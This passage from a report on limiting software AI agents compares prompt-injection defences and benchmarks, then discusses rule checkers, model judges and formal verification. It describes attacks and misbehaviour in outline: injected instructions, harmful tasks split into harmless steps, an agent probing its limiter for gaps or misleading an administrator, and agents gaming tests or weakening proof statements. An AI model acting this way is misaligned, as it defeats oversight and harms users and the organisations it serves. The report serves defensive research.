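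| CaMeL in each agent | AgentDojo with several agents | 12.9%, then 0.2% | 21.6 points lower on another benchmark |
| Multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo with several agents | 12.9%, then 0% | 24.8 points lower on another benchmark |

The results in different rows can't be compared directly. Even with the same benchmark and the same model, GPT-4o, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded in 39.9 per cent of runs in Progent's tests and 25.2 per cent in FORGE's. Most of the tests measure resistance to an attacker, so they are weak evidence of how often the same rules would have prevented a loss like the one at PocketOS, where nobody was attacking.

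All these systems depend on the rules being right. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule checker, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because a program can apply a bad rule identically every time. It recommends testing rules as one would test software, including with scenarios that someone else wrote.

Rules can also be too strict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that blocks every action if the rule checker fails, which is sensible for most office work. But its field tests showed that when rules are too narrow, developers turn the protection off entirely.

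### How each kind of limit meets the six conditions

The table shows whether the limits companies can use today meet the six conditions for a safe and useful limiter. It assumes a competent set-up, in which the agent has no administrator rights.

| Limit | All routes pass it | Measurable threshold | Fast enough | Safe fallback | Agent can't alter it | Room for useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
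| Spending and rate caps | Partly, if other accounts exist | Met | Met | Mostly | Met, if the service keeps the count | Met |
| Read-only or scoped credentials | Partly, if other keys are in reach | Mostly | Met | Mostly | Met, if the agent can't issue keys | Partly |
| File and network sandboxes | Mostly, on that computer | Partly, because location says little about content | Met | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
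| Allowlists | Partly, if a listed tool can run any command | Partly | Met | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Human approval | Partly, only for listed actions | Partly, because it depends on judgement | Met, because the action waits | Mostly | Mostly | Partly, because people have limited time |
| Rules on each call | Partly, only for monitored calls | Partly | Met | Partly | Mostly | Varies with the rules |

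Caps and restricted credentials work best, largely because a remote service can enforce them on equipment the agent doesn't control. A company can also set them up at little cost, without predicting what the agent will try. A sensible order is to restrict every credential first, then add caps on totals, and then use detailed rules for the remaining actions.

Refusing a call is usually a safe fallback, just as zero output from a stimulator can't damage tissue, but it can cause harm when a task is half done. Suppose an agent moving a customer to a later flight cancels the old booking, and a spending cap then blocks the new one. The customer is left without a seat even though each decision followed the rules. A limiter could avoid this by checking both steps before allowing the first, or by requiring the agent to reserve the new seat before giving up the old one.

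## Which harms by software agents can a fixed limit not prevent?

A spending cap stops an agent from paying too much, but it does not stop a small payment to a fraudster. Whether an action causes harm often depends on what it means, what came before it or how a person responds, and a limiter may be unable to measure any of these.

### Harm that depends on meaning

Suppose an agent answers email for a shop that sells heaters. It correctly tells one customer that a heater is safe to leave on overnight, but tells another the same thing about a heater that can catch fire. The two emails can be the same length, use the same tool and need the same permission, so a limiter that checks only those properties must either allow both or block both.

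Charge is easier to limit than dishonesty in email because animal experiments provided a rough threshold that a circuit can check each pulse against. No experiment could find a similar threshold for dishonesty, because honest and dishonest messages overlap on everything that is easy to measure.

Whether a command is harmful can also depend on where it came from. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to delete the file with ID 13. The deletion is routine if the user wrote the instruction, but an attack if the instruction came from an untrusted document.

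A fixed rule has to treat an action the same way in every context, even if the action is needed in one and harmful in another. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, consider an agent that needs a payment tool to refund a customer but not to summarise an inbox. A rule that always allows payments exposes the user to theft during the summary, and a rule that always forbids them blocks the refund. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) argues that rule writers can't foresee every context, so their rules are too strict in some and too loose in others.

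One answer is to write new rules for each task. In Sapien, before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy listing the permitted sequences of tool calls. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the agent must first read the list of invoices, and can then pay only Acme and only the invoiced amount. For a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", the policy contains a gap that the model fills in after the agent has fetched the list.

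Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien's policies by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks, compared with 83 to 87 per cent for a list of allowed tools written for each task.

The results were worse on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, where the researchers chose attacks that used the same tools and data as the user's task. Sapien ruled out 65 per cent of the 212 attacks, and the tool list ruled out 32 per cent. In one attack, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants the summary to present a candidate's rejection as a strong recommendation. The agent has to write the file in either case, so withholding permission to write it would also prevent an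 honest summary.

Sapien only slightly reduced agents' success on a sample of the longer tasks, from 45 of 80 runs to 43. Some failures came from rules that were too literal, such as one that required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Sapien also takes the user's request as given, so it won't stop an agent from writing a scam email for a user who asks for one.

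### A second model as judge

A language model can check some of what a formula can't. For example, before the agent emails a summary of notes to a colleague, Sapien can have another model check whether the email is faithful to the notes. This judge receives only the notes and the email, which gives an attacker fewer places to hide instructions. It can block emails that the other rules allow, but it can't override their blocks. If an attacker fools the judge, a misleading summary may go out, but only to that colleague.

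The judge may make the same errors as the agent. Suppose one in 100 of the agent's emails contains a misleading summary. If the judge misses one in ten of these, and its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, one email in 1,000 goes out with a misleading summary. But if both are the same model and tend to misread the notes in the same way, the judge might miss half, and one email in 200 would go out with a misleading summary. A car is open to the same kind of common-cause failure if its brakes rely on the vision network that steers it. Using a judge from another developer may help, but two models trained on much the same text could still miss the same errors.

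Judges also make mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a study in which model judges missed a quarter of the faults in written descriptions of what a program should do. One of Sapien's judges made the opposite mistake and blocked a legitimate change to a rent payment, because the user had called the payment a standing order and the bank's records listed it as a single payment. Tiffany and colleagues assume in their security results that every judge approves everything, so those results do not depend on the judges' accuracy.

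It is sensible to use a judge as an extra check, so that the fixed rules still apply if the judge fails. When the fixed rules cannot prevent a harm, as with the heater email, the judge may be the only check.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Several actions that are each harmless can add up to a harmful one, which a fixed limit on single actions would not prevent. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) built a benchmark of harmful tasks that divide into about six steps on average, each of which looks harmless alone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) adds that an attacker can spread the steps over time and among several agents, and that nobody can list every harmful aim in advance.

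A running total works for money because every purchase adds to the same sum, but the risk from disclosing information depends on which details are combined. A clinic's agent might reveal a patient's age in one reply, postcode in another and appointment date in a third. None of these identifies the patient alone, but together they may. A monitor that tracks what the agent has already disclosed, as FORGE does for untrusted and confidential data, can block the third reply if someone has written a rule about that combination. With 20 kinds of detail, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so a person is unlikely to have considered them all. The clinic could instead allow only one detail per patient, but then the agent couldn't answer many ordinary questions.

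When there are several agents, they also have to share the record. If one company runs them all, it can keep a single history. But if the clinic's agent reveals the patient's age and a pharmacy's agent reveals the postcode, neither organisation has the full history. Combining their records would expose more of the patient's data, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

### Routes that the limiter doesn't check

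An agent that can write and run code can do almost anything its computer allows. Toolathlon includes a tool that runs any Python program, and Tiffany and colleagues removed it from every agent they tested, with or without Sapien. They also required Sapien to restrict which shell commands an agent could use, for example by allowing only a text search. Removing the Python tool affected only a handful of tasks in the benchmark, but a coding agent could not do most of its job without such a tool.

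An agent may also find another route without an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that failed to find what it was looking for, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. If its task didn't require email, removing the email tool would have prevented the emails.

Narrowing an agent's tools in this way is the most dependable remedy because it removes the route to harm instead of trying to judge each use of that route. It works best for an agent with one job. A general assistant is useful because it can take on tasks its designers didn't anticipate, and each tool removed reduces its ability to do so.

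An agent can also cause harm by persuading people to act. An agent without permission to delete a database could tell an administrator that the database is an unused copy. If the administrator believes it and deletes the database, the agent has only sent a message. The company can protect itself by limiting the administrator's account as well, or by requiring a second person to check a record that the agent can't edit. Neither measure would protect a customer whom the agent talks into a bad investment.

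### Controllers that can reason about the limiter

A stimulation rule has no information about its clamp. It may repeatedly request too much current, but it doesn't search for requests that the clamp handles badly. A software agent can read documentation and error messages, and may be able to work out from them what its limiter checks. Sapien shows the agent its policy and explains each refusal to help the agent find a permitted way to finish the task. The same information could help an agent with a harmful goal find a gap in the policy.

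A fixed limit works for every controller if every output passes through the limiter and every permitted output is harmless. If those conditions only almost hold, it matters whether the controller can find the exceptions. Suppose a limiter wrongly passes one harmful request in a million. A controller that makes 1,000 harmful requests at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting one through, while an agent that can work out which harmful request will pass needs only one attempt.

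We can therefore learn little about such an agent from failure rates measured with random faults. Tiffany and colleagues' method is better suited to it. They gave a model the policy and an attacker's goal and had it search for a permitted way to reach that goal. The method still depends on how well the model searches, although the researchers examined the undecided cases themselves.

An agent might also affect its limiter through the people or programs that maintain the rules. If the agent drafts the next version of the rules file, denying it write access to the current one is not enough.

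### When stopping does damage

Sapien can block a forbidden call, but it can't make the agent finish its work. If an attacker persuades the agent to give up halfway, the agent makes no forbidden call, so Sapien has nothing to block.

Suppose an agent is replacing the password that ten programs use to reach a database. It changes the password and updates four of the programs, but then a limiter stops it, leaving the other six unable to connect. Once the agent has changed the password, doing nothing is no longer a safe fallback, just as it isn't for a patient who relies on stimulation.

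The company could avoid this by keeping the old password valid until all ten programs have the new one. Many databases offer similar protection through transactions, which apply a group of changes together or not at all. Deleted files can be kept in a recoverable folder for 30 days, and outgoing payments can be held for ten minutes. These measures also limit the damage from harmful actions that the limiter let through, if someone notices in time, but they can't take back an email that somebody has read.

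### Guaranteed safe AI

These remedies deal with the gaps one at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general framework with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification in that world model.

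The guarantee has to be quantitative, but it can set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling out harm entirely. The shield for the hot water tank fits this description. Its world model is the range of possible flows in and out, its specification is that the tank never overflows or runs dry, and its verifier is the program that solves the game.

The world model can leave things out, but Dalrymple and colleagues say it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, allow for more than can really happen as a precaution. Two flow rates and a timer are enough to model the tank, but a model for the agent that writes to customers would have to cover what people do after reading an email.

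*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's supporters, singles out two critics. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers have known the practical limits of verification for decades, and is extremely sceptical that verification will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

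A commenter on Dickson's essay accepts that the transition would be hard, but argues that engineers should design systems whose safety can be proved. This is a good answer for a payment service or a firewall, which engineers can keep simple. It doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection for the email agent, because simplifying the agent doesn't make the people it writes to any less complicated.

A broader objection is that nobody can prove a sufficiently general AI is safe, because no method can decide for every possible program whether it is safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge research centre, points out that a program that prints one sentence and stops is perfectly predictable, and that researchers have verified far more complex software. A verifier can also reject any program it fails to prove safe. This would exclude some harmless programs,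 but the verifier would not need to decide every case.

### What the UK programme has delivered

Britain's research funding agency ARIA has backed this idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally led. The 2024 plan was to put powerful AI behind a verified "gatekeeper" in real industries, and so build agreement that such AI should be deployed only this way.

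Much of that plan has changed. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition for a team to develop the machine learning. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as expecting ordinary commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

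In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, its current director, Ammann, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The plan still lists a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller (the Simplex arrangement) among the programme's possible applications.

By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme had funded a broad set of theoretical projects and some early applications. One team had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. On the programme's web page, ARIA also announces £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The page describes no general-purpose AI system working behind a gatekeeper. The programme runs until the end of 2027, but its main aim is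 now to make proofs easier to produce and more widely useful.

### Cheaper proofs and the right specification

Formal proofs about software have become much easier to produce. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explained that language models suit this work because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects the bad ones, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes using AI agents to verify the core of a small operating system, including how it handles interrupts and power failures. A sandbox depends on code of this kind, so proofs about it could make an agent's limits harder to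 break.

In the work on libraries, the specifications mostly existed already. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic converted existing tests, which feed a program many inputs to see if it crashes, into statements that it never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. Almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash. Mathematics can also start from an agreed specification. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* concerns a theorem whose first proof took 129 pages but whose statement fits on one line and is not in dispute.

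Most software has no such agreed statement. Lorica's *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by stopping it from storing the data. The database passed every test because everyone had assumed it would store data, and no test checked that it did. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that errors that break such unwritten rules rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for.

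In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real programming problems to measure how much the specification matters. It solved 85 per cent unaided and 95 per cent when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than unaided, and only 56 per cent of those specifications passed an audit. The ones that failed typically covered only part of what the program had to do.

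A faulty program can pass a proof if its specification is also wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an encryption program that packed two bits into each number, which was correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The specification contained the same mistake, so every proof succeeded. Tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the error.

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does formal verification, describe a model that had to translate a false mathematical claim into formal language. The claim was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's version required x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Since no such x exists, the claim had no counterexample and became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is supposed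 to prove.

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, because what the user wants exists only in the user's head. More computing power can help by producing examples and awkward cases, but the user still has to judge them.

Making proofs easier therefore helps limiters most where the rule is already clear. An engineer could prove that a payment service never lets a day's spending exceed $500, even when two orders arrive at the same moment, or that a sandbox never lets a program write outside its folder. Neither proof would stop the agent from telling a customer that a dangerous heater is safe.
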